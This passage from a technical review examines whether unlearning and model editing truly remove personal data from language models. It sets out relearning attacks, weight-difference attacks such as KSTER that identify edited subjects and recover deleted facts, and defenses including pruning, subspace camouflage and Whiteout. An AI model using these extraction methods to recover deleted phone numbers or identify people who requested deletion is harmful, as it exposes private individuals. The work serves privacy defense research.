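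A high value doesn't prove that a layer still holds the phone numbers, because the measure covers everything in the hidden states and private details may contribute very little to it. But the pattern fits the logit lens results on GPT-J, where answers missing from the output were still readable several layers earlier.

Chen and colleagues therefore tried pulling the hidden states back to where they had been before the model trained on the emails. For the layers from $l_0$ up to the output, their loss is

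$$\sum_{l \ge l_0} \alpha_l \,\big\lVert h_l - h_l^{\text{base}} \big\rVert^2$$

where $h_l^{\text{base}}$ is the hidden state of the earlier model and $\alpha_l$ a weight for each layer. Starting at layer 20, fine-tuning recovered 34.1% of the unlearned details and 30.4% of the others, and the model answered news questions as well as before. Starting at layer 16 or 24 left recovery between 47% and 50%. The method needs a copy of the model from before it learned the data. That copy exists in an experiment like this one, but not for an address that a model learned in the middle of pretraining.

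### A score that returned from 0 to 78

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of a long series of deletion requests. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code over 100 successive requests. Its accuracy on the deleted text fell from 78.9% to zero. Rewording the prompts, adding a standard jailbreak or giving five examples brought back at most 0.03%, and 4-bit rounding brought back nothing, but relearning restored accuracy to 78.2%.

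The researchers then varied the type and amount of data the attacker trained on, measuring the amount relative to the size of the forget set. The table shows the model's accuracy on the deleted text after fine-tuning.

| Amount of training text | Deleted text | Text to be kept | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

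The right-hand column is weaker evidence than it looks. Unrelated text can't teach the model the deleted abstracts, but the unlearning had probably ruined the model as a whole. At a slightly lower learning rate, the same procedure cut accuracy on the text to be kept from 65.5% to 6.2%. Fine-tuning on any ordinary text would help such a model predict words again, including the many words of an abstract that anyone could predict. Without a comparison model that had never seen the abstracts, nobody can say how much of the 65.7% is memory. Given the probable damage, the failure of the prompts and of rounding shows only that a ruined model doesn't recover when the attacker changes its weights little or not at all.

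Xu and colleagues classify forgetting by whether it is reversible and whether it is catastrophic. It is reversible if relearning restores nearly all of the original accuracy on the deleted data, and irreversible if a large loss remains. It is catastrophic if the model also forgets the data it should keep. A developer wants forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic. In most of their runs, forgetting was reversible. With a high learning rate and 100 deletion requests it was often irreversible, but only because the model had collapsed. With gradient ascent at the highest rate, accuracy was 2.1% on the deleted text after relearning and 1.8% on the rest.

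One reported method, WAGLE, seemed to make forgetting irreversible, in the sense that particular attacks failed to undo it. WAGLE changes only the weights with the most influence on the deleted data. It lowered accuracy on that data from 78.9% to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated text raised it to just 31.5%. However, accuracy on the text to be kept fell from 65.5% to 51.4%, a considerable loss for forgetting classed as non-catastrophic. The attack was also weak because the attacker had none of the forget set, a tenth of which had been enough to restore performance in the main experiments.

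The researchers suggest measuring how far the model's hidden states have moved from their original positions, as a warning sign that doesn't require running an attack. With gradient ascent on Yi-6B at three learning rates, the average distance was about 10 and 12 at the two lower rates, where relearning restored the accuracy, and 133 at the highest, where it didn't. Distances between these extremes don't reliably predict recovery. Yi-6B's score returned to 78% in the experiment where its hidden states had moved by 32, but weaker attacks failed to restore it after WAGLE had moved them by only 12 or 26. The scale also differs from model to model. Qwen3-14B recovered after its hidden states had moved by 40, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct recovered only about half of its accuracy after NPO had moved them by 1.3.

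### Changing the directions that vary least

Several groups have tried to make deletion survive fine-tuning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the vectors that a model's feed-forward layers produce for the deleted texts. These vectors vary a great deal along a few directions and very little along thousands of others. Ordinary unlearning mostly moves them along the few high-variance directions. A relearning attack often reversed more than 90% of that movement, but much less of the movement along the low-variance directions.

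Their explanation treats the model as approximately linear in its weights. Training on the attacker's texts then pushes the vectors along each direction in proportion to how much the texts vary along it. Every step closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, and that fraction is proportional to the variance $\sigma_k^2$ of direction $k$. After $T$ steps, the share of the change that the attack has reversed is

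$$\text{Recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

for some constant $c$. The number of steps needed for a given recovery is thus inversely proportional to the variance. If $c\,\sigma_k^2$ is 0.1 for one direction, the attacker reverses 90% of the change in about 23 steps. A direction with a hundredth of the variance needs about 2,300 steps, and after 23 it has recovered only 2%.

The defense, called MCU, removes the average vector and the directions with the highest variance before computing the unlearning loss, so the loss acts on what remains. The researchers argue that training for longer doesn't help an attacker, because the attacker's gradients along low-variance directions largely cancel out across examples. This argument depends on the linear approximation and on the attacker's texts varying along the same main directions as the deleted ones.

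They tested the defense with Deeb and Roger's held-out design, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 80% of the deleted facts and testing it on the other 20%. They started from MLP Breaking, which trains the feed-forward layers to turn their outputs away from the original direction. They also combined MCU with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the gradient. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy before and after the attack.

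| Method | Cyber-security questions | Years of events |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 68.4 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| with MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
| with CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| with CIR and MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

Adding MCU alone made only a small difference. CIR produced most of the effect, and adding MCU to it improved results by another 6 to 9 points. The best results come fairly close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, with almost no loss of general knowledge.

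An experiment on the cyber-security questions supports the explanation. Removing the top 32 directions lowered accuracy after the attack to 31.6%, whereas removing 32 middle-ranked or random directions left it at about 37%, no better than CIR alone. But on a set of biology questions, removing only the top two directions made the defense worse than CIR alone, with accuracy after the attack at 36.7% instead of 29.7%.

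Xiao and colleagues did not test personal data. They believe that the low-variance directions hold what is specific to each text. If they are right, a phone number should lie largely in those directions, which would make the approach promising for privacy. It would also need to be tested on phone numbers that the model learned in pretraining.

### Removing weights that the attacker's data don't use

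Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, propose a defense closer to a localized edit. Their method, Forget–Retain Pruning, sets about 3% of the feed-forward weights to zero. It favors weights that matter for the deleted data and not for the data to keep. The weight $W_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to output $i$ of a layer, and its importance for the deleted data is

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{f}}{x_j^{r} + \epsilon}$$

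where $x_j^{f}$ and $x_j^{r}$ are the typical sizes of input $j$ on the deleted data and on the data to keep, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Fine-tuning changes a weight in proportion to its gradient, and the gradient of $W_{ij}$ contains the input $x_j$ as a factor. If the attacker's texts hardly activate input $j$, the gradient is close to zero and the pruned weight stays near zero. An attacker who has some of the deleted data can activate these inputs, so pruning should protect less well against that attacker.

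The tests used TOFU and measured extraction strength, which is 1 minus the share of an answer the model must be given before it completes the rest correctly. A model that needs nine words of a ten-word answer scores 0.1. When an attacker fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B only on data it was meant to keep, extraction strength rose to 0.39 if gradient ascent had been used to delete the data, and to 0.29 for both RMU and NPO. With pruning it reached 0.10, compared with 0.06 for a model that had never seen the deleted authors and had the same fine-tuning.

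Pruning weakened the model's other abilities. The pruned model scored 0.41 on the data to keep, against 0.59 for the model never trained on the authors. This general damage could explain some of its resistance, so the researchers also compared versions of RMU and pruning that had lost about the same amount of ability. The attack still recovered two to five times more of the deleted data from the RMU versions.

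The study tested a proposal that unlearned models resist relearning if their weights have moved far enough from the original. The researchers added random noise to the feed-forward weights of Qwen2.5-14B until the weights had moved nearly as far as under pruning. The noisy model then lost accuracy under attack instead of gaining it, so it would have counted as robust. But the noise had lowered its accuracy on the hazardous questions only from 58.3% to 56.2%, so the attack had almost no lost accuracy to restore.

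### How the attacker's settings change the result

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues also repeated their attack on TOFU with different settings. The table gives the extraction strength for each. The attacker trained on the deleted data together with data the model was meant to keep, except in the last row. The attacker used AdamW, a common optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), except in the two rows that name another.

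| Attack | Never saw the data | RMU | NPO | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| Learning rate 0.000005 | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| Learning rate 0.00001 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| Learning rate 0.00002 | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |
| The same, with SGD | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.091 | 0.064 |
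| The same, with Adagrad | 0.083 | 0.597 | 0.208 | 0.137 |
| Learning rate 0.00001, ten passes | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |
| Learning rate 0.00001, data to keep only | 0.059 | 0.039 | 0.097 | 0.099 |

At the lowest learning rate, RMU looks safer than every other method, and even than the model that never saw the data. Doubling the rate makes it the least safe by a wide margin. At the highest rate with AdamW, the attack damages all the models so much that they look alike. The difference reappears with Adagrad but not with SGD.

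Most of these attackers already had the data they were trying to recover, so these results don't show what an outsider could extract. The model not previously trained on the data learned much of it in ten passes, reaching 0.365. The other models learned it much faster, which suggests they had kept traces of it. But how quickly a model learns also depends on its general condition, and the pruned model was in worse condition than the others.

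In the last row, which comes closest to a true extraction attack, RMU did best and pruning did no better than NPO. This seems to contradict the earlier result, in which the same kind of attack raised RMU's score to 0.29. But the two experiments used RMU models trained with different settings, so knowing the method isn't enough to predict the outcome.

One failed attack at one learning rate is therefore weak evidence that the data was removed. A tester can at least check that the attack works by using the same settings to recover data from a model whose unlearning is known to be shallow.

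The DEPN, PME and REVS studies didn't fine-tune their edited models, so we can only infer how their edits would hold up. For PME, the gradient argument behind pruning suggests that fine-tuning on unrelated text might leave the edit mostly in place. The edit responds to the activations at the end of particular passages from the Enron emails, and unrelated text would rarely produce those activations. An attacker who trained the model on other Enron passages, with the correct addresses at the end, would produce similar activations and be much more likely to undo the edit.

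## Comparing the weights before and after an edit

When the developer of an open model publishes an edited version, anyone who kept a copy of the original can subtract one set of weights from the other to see exactly what the edit changed. In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) used this difference to identify whom an edit concerned and which fact it changed, then prompted the original model for the answer. Their attack, KSTER, recovered about three-quarters of the original answers on CounterFact.

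The logit lens attacks on GPT-J started from the deleted prompt, which a data owner would know but an outsider might not. KSTER starts from long lists of names and questions instead. If a developer had edited 100 people's phone numbers out of a model, the attacker would first have to identify those people, and the weight changes made by ROME or MEMIT reveal who they are.

### How the edit records its subjects

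ROME and MEMIT both begin with a subject's key $k$ and a new value $v^{*}$ that the layer should output for it. Let $r = v^{*} - Wk$ be the change needed in the layer's output. Let $C = K_0K_0^{T}$, where $K_0$ holds keys from Wikipedia text, as in the PME formula. ROME's update is

$$\Delta W = \frac{r\,k^{T}C^{-1}}{k^{T}C^{-1}k}$$

Multiplying this by $k$ cancels the denominator and leaves $r$, so the edited layer outputs exactly $v^{*}$. For $N$ edits at once, MEMIT puts the keys into the columns of a matrix $K$ and the desired changes into the columns of $R$:

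$$\Delta W = R\,K^{T}\big(C + KK^{T}\big)^{-1}$$

In ROME's formula, $r$ is a column and $k^{T}C^{-1}$ is a row, so every row of $\Delta W$ is a multiple of $k^{T}C^{-1}$. If the attacker multiplies $\Delta W$ by $C$, every row becomes a multiple of $k^{T}$, which reveals the direction of the key even if the attacker knows nothing about the new answer.

MEMIT's formula takes one more step. Multiplying out the brackets shows that

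$$K^{T}C^{-1}\big(C + KK^{T}\big) = \big(I + K^{T}C^{-1}K\big)K^{T}$$

Moving the two bracketed matrices to the opposite sides and substituting into MEMIT's formula gives

$$\Delta W\,C = R\,\big(I + K^{T}C^{-1}K\big)^{-1}K^{T}$$

Each row of this product is a weighted sum of the rows of $K^{T}$, which are the keys of the edited subjects. The row space of $\Delta W\,C$ (all the vectors that its rows can combine to form) therefore lies in the span of those keys. If the keys are linearly independent and so are the columns of $R$, the row space is the whole span. The attacker can then also find the number of facts the developer edited, which equals the rank of $\Delta W$.

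### Matching names to the edit

The attacker extracts $N$ perpendicular unit vectors that span the row space, using a standard matrix factorization called singular value decomposition, and puts them into the columns of a matrix $V_N$. For each name on the list, the attacker runs the original model on a generic sentence such as "The mother tongue of Jane Smith is" and records the key $k_c$ at the last token of the name. The name's score is

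$$\rho = \frac{\lVert V_N^{T}k_c \rVert}{\lVert k_c \rVert}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the candidate's key and the span of the edited keys. It is 1 if the key lies in the span and 0 if it is perpendicular to it.

A two-dimensional example with $C$ as the identity matrix shows the calculation. Suppose the edited subject's key is $k = (3,4)$ and the edit has to change the output by $r = (5,10)$. ROME's update is

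$$\Delta W = \frac{1}{25}\begin{pmatrix}5\\10\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3 & 4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\\1.2 & 1.6\end{pmatrix}$$

Both rows point in the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. A candidate with the key $(3,4)$ scores $(0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4)/5 = 1$. A candidate with the key $(1,0)$ scores 0.6, and one with the key $(4,-3)$ scores 0. The attacker correctly picks the first candidate.

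Two independent edits would span the whole plane and every candidate would score 1, so the attack works only when there are far fewer edits than entries in a key. Keys in real models are long enough to allow many edits. In Llama-3-8B, a key has 14,336 entries, so a random vector of that length would score only about 0.08 against 100 edited keys ($\sqrt{100/14{,}336}$). Real keys are more similar to each other than random vectors are, so unrelated names will score higher than 0.08.

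The attacker doesn't know which sentence the developer used for the edit, but this matters little because the key depends mostly on the name. Sun and colleagues put each of ten famous people's names into ten different sentences and found that each person's keys were very similar across the sentences. The attack uses the earliest edited layer, where the input is the same in the original and edited models.

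### Finding the question and asking the old model

The second stage looks for the question that the developer edited. Editing in a new answer usually makes the model almost certain of it, so the entropy $H$ of the next-token probabilities falls sharply for that question. For each subject $s$ found in the first stage and each candidate prompt $q$, the attacker computes

$$\text{score}(q) = \frac{H_{\text{old}}(s,q) - H_{\text{new}}(s,q)}{H_{\text{new}}(s,q) + \epsilon}$$

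where $\epsilon$ again just prevents division by zero. Suppose that the entropy for "Jane Smith's phone number is" drops from 4 bits to 0.1, and for "Jane Smith lives in" from 4 bits to 3. The first prompt scores 39 and the second 0.33. Dividing by the new entropy favors prompts to which the edited model gives a nearly certain answer.

The attacker then puts the name and the highest-ranked prompts to the original model, which still gives its old answers.

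The second stage can work without the original model. Choosing the prompts with the lowest entropy in the edited model put the right prompt in the top 20 almost as often as the full method did (92% to 99% of the time on CounterFact, compared with 94% to 99%). The full method was clearly better at ranking the right prompt first, succeeding for about half of the subjects, compared with a third using entropy alone.

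This stage depends on the developer's objective. Sun and colleagues tested edits that install a new answer, and an edit toward "dummy" should leave a similar trace. Fact Erasure and Max-Entropy might raise the entropy instead, which would put the true prompt near the bottom of the ranking. An attacker who suspected this could reverse the ranking.

### How much KSTER recovered

The researchers tested the attack on GPT-J, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the same two datasets of public facts that Patil and colleagues used. The list of names came from the first 2,000 entries of each dataset, and the list of prompts had 1,000 entries. Both lists always included the right answers.

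With both sets of weights, the attack identified 93% to 100% of the edited subjects in batches of 10, 50 or 100 edits made with MEMIT or AlphaEdit. For single ROME edits, it always found the subject. The researchers compared this with a gray-box attack that uses only the two models' output scores. It puts each name into a generic sentence and picks the names for which the two models' predictions differ most. The gray-box attack worked about as well on some small batches but much worse on larger ones. With 100 edits, it found 43% to 69% of the subjects on Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, but at least 86% on GPT-J.

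The table shows the results for 100 MEMIT edits. In the last two columns, an attack counts as successful if the right prompt, or the original answer, is among the top 20 candidates for that subject.

| Dataset | Model | Subjects, from weights | Subjects, from output scores | Prompt in top 20 | Answer in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | GPT-J | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| | Llama-3 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
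| | Qwen2.5 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| zsRE | GPT-J | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| | Llama-3 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| | Qwen2.5 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

With one guess, the attack recovered 32% to 35% of the answers on CounterFact and 7% to 28% on zsRE. For Qwen2.5 on zsRE, it recovered the right answer more often than it recovered the right prompt, presumably because different questions about a subject can have the same answer.

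Some edits were hard to identify because they affected more than the intended fact. When the researchers edited where the band Anaal Nathrakh was created, the attack ranked the true prompt only 17th. The highest-ranked prompts included other questions about location, such as where the band's headquarters are, because the edit had also changed the model's answers to those. In other failures, the edit left the model less certain than before, and the true prompt ranked near the bottom.

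The first stage still works well when the attacker knows less. Adding names from the film database IMDb until the list had 10 million entries lowered subject recall for Llama-3 on CounterFact only from 0.99 to 0.96. This test may be somewhat easy, since many CounterFact subjects are places or organizations whose keys could differ from those of personal names. The attacker can also estimate $C$ from public text. For MEMIT, 100 samples were enough, whereas the developer would normally use 100,000.

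Publishing less often doesn't help much either. When the researchers made ten successive batches of 100 edits and compared only the first and last versions, the attack still identified at least 95% of the subjects.

### What changes for a phone number

An attacker seeking personal data could probably get a list of names easily, such as a staff directory or a customer list, and the IMDb test suggests that the list can be very long. Finding the question should be easier than in the experiments, since most attackers would want only a few kinds of personal details.

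The last step is likely to be much harder. The original model may have memorized a phone number but fail to give it when prompted with the person's name, as Huang and colleagues found with email addresses, so the 74% to 81% for public facts is probably far too high for private phone numbers. Still, an attacker who has narrowed millions of people down to 100 can spend much more effort on each one, for instance by sampling many answers or fine-tuning the original model.

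Even without the phone numbers, the attacker may learn who asked for a deletion, which could itself be sensitive. Someone who asked a developer to remove an old court case would probably not want to appear on a list of people who wanted information removed.

KSTER relies on formulas that other editing methods may not share. The PME update has the same form as MEMIT's, but its keys come from the ends of 200-token passages rather than from names. An attacker would need a list of candidate passages, and anyone who has the right passage probably already has the email address that follows it.

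REVS could be easier to reverse. An attacker could subtract a neuron's old column from its new one, multiply the result by the output matrix $U$ and look for the token whose score fell most. This should reveal the demoted token without a list of candidates, but Sun and colleagues didn't test their attack on REVS.

### Hiding the edit among decoys

The researchers also propose a defense called subspace camouflage. It mixes the true keys with those of unrelated decoy subjects, $K_d$:

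$$\tilde{K} = K + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert K \rVert}{\lVert K_d \rVert}\,K_d$$

The strength $\alpha$ sets how much the decoys contribute. The defense then replaces the MEMIT update with

$$\Delta W_{\text{def}} = \Delta W\,K\,\big(\tilde{K}^{T}C^{-1}K\big)^{-1}\tilde{K}^{T}C^{-1}$$

Multiplying this by $K$ gives $\Delta W\,K$, so the new update has the same effect on the edited subjects as the old one. But the row space of $\Delta W_{\text{def}}\,C$ now lies in the span of the mixed keys.

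In the two-dimensional example, suppose the decoy's key is $(4,-3)$. At strength 1 the mixed key is $(7,1)$, and at strength 5 it is $(23,-11)$. The candidates' scores change as follows:

| Candidate | No camouflage | Strength 1 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited subject (3,4) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Unrelated subject (1,0) | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Decoy (4,−3) | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.98 |

In the example, the update at strength 1 also changes the layer's output for the decoy by $(5,10)$, as much as for the edited subject. At strength 5, it changes the decoy's output five times as much. The matrix $C$ makes the effect less simple in a real model, but camouflage still damages what the model knows about the decoys.

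Sun and colleagues tested the defense on Llama-3 with 100 CounterFact edits. They measured the average rank of the true subjects on the attacker's list, drawn from 2,000 dataset entries. A perfect attack would put the 100 subjects in the first 100 places, for an average rank of 50.5, while random guessing would average about 1,000. The table also shows how often the edited model gave the intended new answer and how often the MEMIT-edited model still answered correctly about the decoys.

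| Strength | MEMIT: average rank | MEMIT: edits that work | AlphaEdit: average rank | AlphaEdit: edits that work | Facts about decoys (MEMIT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.8 | 95% | 50.8 | 94% | 51% |
| 1 | 148.6 | 98% | 150.3 | 99% | 51% |
| 3 | 206.5 | 96% | 234.9 | 100% | 43% |
| 5 | 394.1 | 96% | 398.9 | 100% | 36% |
| 7 | 634.4 | 91% | 614.0 | 46% | 23% |

Without camouflage, the attack was nearly perfect. At camouflage strength 5, the edits still worked, but the true subjects fell to an average rank of about 394. At strength 7, editing quality dropped, especially for AlphaEdit.

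An average rank of 394 is still much better for the attacker than random guessing, and some of the true subjects could remain near the top. The defense was weaker on zsRE. With MEMIT, the true subjects' average rank was only 162 at strength 3, and 59% of edits worked at strength 4. For a single ROME edit on CounterFact, the true subject's average rank was 12.6 at strength 5 and 17.2 at strength 9, so an attacker with 20 guesses would often find it.

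The researchers prove that an attacker who studies only $\Delta W$ can't tell whether the developer used camouflage, because an ordinary edit with the mixed keys could have produced the same update. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who also queries the models. Camouflage lowered the gray-box attack's subject recall on CounterFact from 66% to 3% at strength 5, but that attack puts every name into the same generic sentence. An attacker looking for deleted phone numbers could ask both models for each person's number and see whose answer changed. Camouflage can't prevent this, because the purpose of the edit is to change that answer. With 2,000 names, this would take only 2,000 questions per model.

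### Retraining without the data

Comparing the old and new weights can also reveal deleted data when the developer uses ordinary unlearning instead of an editing formula. Unlearning moves the weights roughly along the gradient of the deleted example, so an attacker can adjust a dummy example until its gradient lines up with the weight difference. In *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) built on an attack developed for images and used weight differences to guide a search for text. They reconstructed deleted texts with more than 80% accuracy in the best cases. They also warn that publishing both models creates a risk even if the unlearning is perfect.

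In *Rethinking Exact Unlearning under Exposure* (published at NeurIPS 2025 as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*), Wu, Pang and colleagues tested this warning on models retrained without the deleted data. For both Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B, they fine-tuned the pretrained weights on a full dataset to make the old model, and separately on the same dataset with 10% removed to make the new one. The new model had never seen the deleted 10%, apart from anything it learned in pretraining.

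The attacker knows the beginning of each deleted text and has both models' scores for the next token. The attack treats the old model's predictions, $p_{\text{old}}$, as a blend of the new model's, $p_{\text{new}}$, and those of an imaginary model, $q$, that follows the deleted data:

$$p_{\text{old}} \propto p_{\text{new}}^{\,1-\lambda}\,q^{\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, says how far training on the deleted data pulled the old model toward it. Solving for $q$, and leaving out a constant, gives

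$$\log q = \log p_{\text{new}} + w\,\big(\log p_{\text{old}} - \log p_{\text{new}}\big), \qquad w = \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

At $w = 1$, this is the old model. A larger $w$ exaggerates the difference between the two models and so favors tokens that the old model learned from the deleted texts. The researchers used $w = 2$ for Phi-1.5 and $w = 1.4$ for Llama-2.

Suppose the attacker wants the last two digits of a patient's year of birth. Both models give "90" a probability of 0.40, but the probability of the correct "87" falls from 0.30 in the old model to 0.05 in the new one. The old model alone would output "90". With $w = 2$, each token's score is proportional to $p_{\text{old}}^2/p_{\text{new}}$, which is 0.4 for "90" and 1.8 for "87", so the combined attack recovers the correct year.

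A junk token can also win this comparison. If a token's probability is $10^{-7}$ in the old model and $10^{-15}$ in the new one, its score is 10. The attack therefore considers only tokens that the old model finds reasonably likely:

$$V' = \{\, v : p_{\text{old}}(v) \ge \gamma \max_{u} p_{\text{old}}(u) \,\}$$

With $\gamma = 10^{-5}$, the cutoff in this example is 0.000004, which excludes the junk token.

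The researchers tested the attack on news articles from MUSE, on TOFU, and on biology papers from WMDP, a benchmark about hazardous knowledge. For TOFU, the attacker had the question and tried to recover the answer. For the other two, the attacker had the first half of each text. The researchers also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro invent 1,000 medical records, and deleted 100 of them. They assumed the attacker might know a patient's name, date of birth and date of visit. The table shows the percentage of texts recovered in full.

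| Data | Model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE news | Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| | Llama-2 | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| | Llama-2 | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| WMDP biology | Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| | Llama-2 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Medical records | Phi-1.5 | 0.0 | 14.0 | 21.0 |

Using both models always worked better than using the old one alone, and it more than doubled the extraction rate for Phi-1.5 on news and biology. On medical data, the difference was only seven records out of 100. The benefit was smaller when the old model had trained for longer and memorized more, because there was less to gain from the comparison.

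Wu, Pang and colleagues tried two defenses. Adding unrelated text to the new model's training data, up to ten times the amount deleted, reduced the leakage only slightly. Adding enough noise to the training reduced the attack's success to about the level achieved using the old model alone, but fine-tuning then taught the new model little about the remaining data.

The attack gained less when the developer used approximate unlearning instead of retraining. On TOFU, the old Phi-1.5 alone recovered 7.0% of the answers. Attacking with both models recovered 12.0% after retraining, but only 7.3% after gradient ascent and 8.0% after NPO. The researchers attribute this to the damage done by approximate unlearning, which obscures the comparison between the models. However, they also used a smaller $w$ for these methods (1.2 instead of 2), which keeps the attack closer to the old model. If their explanation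 is right, an edit that leaves everything else unchanged may give the attacker a clearer signal than one that damages the rest of the model.

### Does the old model already give the data away?

One objection is that anyone with the old model already has the data, so access to the new model adds little risk. This is largely true of Llama-2 on the news articles, where the attack recovered 38.4% of the texts from the old model alone and only 5.4 percentage points more with both models. An attacker with only the old model might also close some of the gap by making more than one guess per text. In the example above, the correct year was the old model's second choice.

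Personal data in a large model is much less exposed when an attacker doesn't know to look for it. KSTER provides strong evidence for this. An attacker with only the original model could question it about 10 million people but couldn't tell which of them had asked for a deletion. With the weight difference, the attacker can identify nearly all of the edited subjects, while other people whose details the model memorized remain hidden among the rest. Asking for a deletion can therefore draw attention to a person nobody would otherwise have looked for.

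The retraining attack improves the text the attacker recovers, but it doesn't help to choose a target, because the attacker already has part of each deleted text. Against a hosted model, the attacker must also have saved the old model's scores for a particular person before the deletion. With open weights, the attacker can choose the target after the deletion.

A hosted service can therefore reduce the risk by withdrawing the old model and limiting the scores it returns. A developer who has published the weights can't withdraw them, and must choose between leaving the data in future versions and publishing an edit that may help an attacker recover it.

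### Why success says nothing about the new weights

None of these attacks shows that the data remains in the new model. KSTER gets its final answer from the original model, so it would work just as well if the edit had removed the fact completely. Even a perfect edit has to change some weights, and those changes can reveal whom the edit concerned.

In the retraining experiment, the new model had never trained on the deleted medical records and completed none of them on its own. Using it alongside the old model still raised the number of records recovered from 14 to 21, because the attack could use the difference between the two models. In Deeb and Roger's terms, the new weights may contain no information about a phone number, while the old and new weights together contain at least as much as the old weights alone.

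A test of removal therefore has to withhold the old model from the attacker. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to this by studying ROME-style edits using only the modified weights. It identifies, with up to 99% accuracy, the new answer that an edit installed. After a deletion, that answer might be only "dummy", which reveals nothing private. But the study also tries to reverse edits. If reversing one made the model give a deleted phone number again, the number must still have been in the edited weights.

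## Replacing a true value with a false one

A developer can also teach a model a believable false value in place of the true one. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) presents a University of Chicago method that fine-tunes a model on about ten short texts, all giving a person the same invented birthday, email address or home address. None of the ten attacks tried in the paper recovered a true value. However, the researchers attacked only five protected details per model and never read the model's intermediate layers.

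### One invented value per person

A date is private only when the model connects it with someone. Whiteout therefore tries to break that connection by tying the person's name to a different date, while leaving the name and the true date in the model. Refusal training leaves the connection in place, and a suitable prompt may get past the refusal.

The developer first chooses the false value. For a birthday, this is a random valid date other than the true one. An invented email address uses a domain that doesn't exist. For a home address, software combines a common house number and street name with a real city, then uses a postal validator to confirm that the address doesn't exist, so that nobody is sent to a stranger's home.

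The model then writes ten varied statements of the false value, such as "X's birth occurred on February 28th, 1971". All ten give the same false value because research on data poisoning has found that a few examples have the most effect when they share one target. For models that reason before answering, the texts include made-up reasoning in the model's usual style. The developer fine-tunes the model on these texts in the ordinary way, which should do little damage to other knowledge because the wording is the model's own.

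### Protection and side effects

The tests covered 21 public figures and 29 invented people. The models could already output the public figures' birthdays. The researchers fine-tuned four of the models on the invented people's details and on any email and home addresses that the models didn't already output consistently. They then collected 100 replies about each protected detail.

Whiteout stopped all seven models from giving the true values. Six were open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, and the seventh was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Questions that described the person without a name, or asked for the birthday indirectly, also failed to recover them. On the open models, more than 80% of replies gave the invented value exactly. The GPT-4o-mini test covered only four birthdays and the addresses of two public buildings, at a cost of about $0.14 per item.

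Ten texts were still enough after the researchers had trained Llama 3.2 on 1,000 texts containing the true value, but Whiteout needed 100 after 10,000 such texts. Protection was still complete with 500 protected birthdays in each of three small open models, and scores on three reasoning tests fell by at most 3 points out of 100. The protected models also still gave correct public facts about five of the celebrities. However, the researchers don't report whether the models could still give other people's birthdays, the facts this training seems most likely to disturb.

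The table compares Llama 3.2 results for Whiteout with those for gradient ascent, NPO and refusal training, each at a light and a heavy setting.

| Method | Details protected | PIQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0% | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Whiteout | 100% | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Gradient ascent, light | 0% | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Gradient ascent, heavy | 100% | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
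| NPO, light | 33% | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NPO, heavy | 100% | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Refusal, light | 0% | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Refusal, heavy | 100% | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

PIQA questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 0.50. The refusal-trained model scored 0.02, probably because it refused to answer, not because it could no longer reason.

None of the three alternatives had a retain set, the usual safeguard against this kind of damage. Ha and colleagues consider this fair because Whiteout doesn't need one. The comparison shows that Whiteout can do without a retain set, but not that it beats unlearning with one, or an edit such as PME, which also installs a replacement value.

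### Ten attacks that recovered nothing

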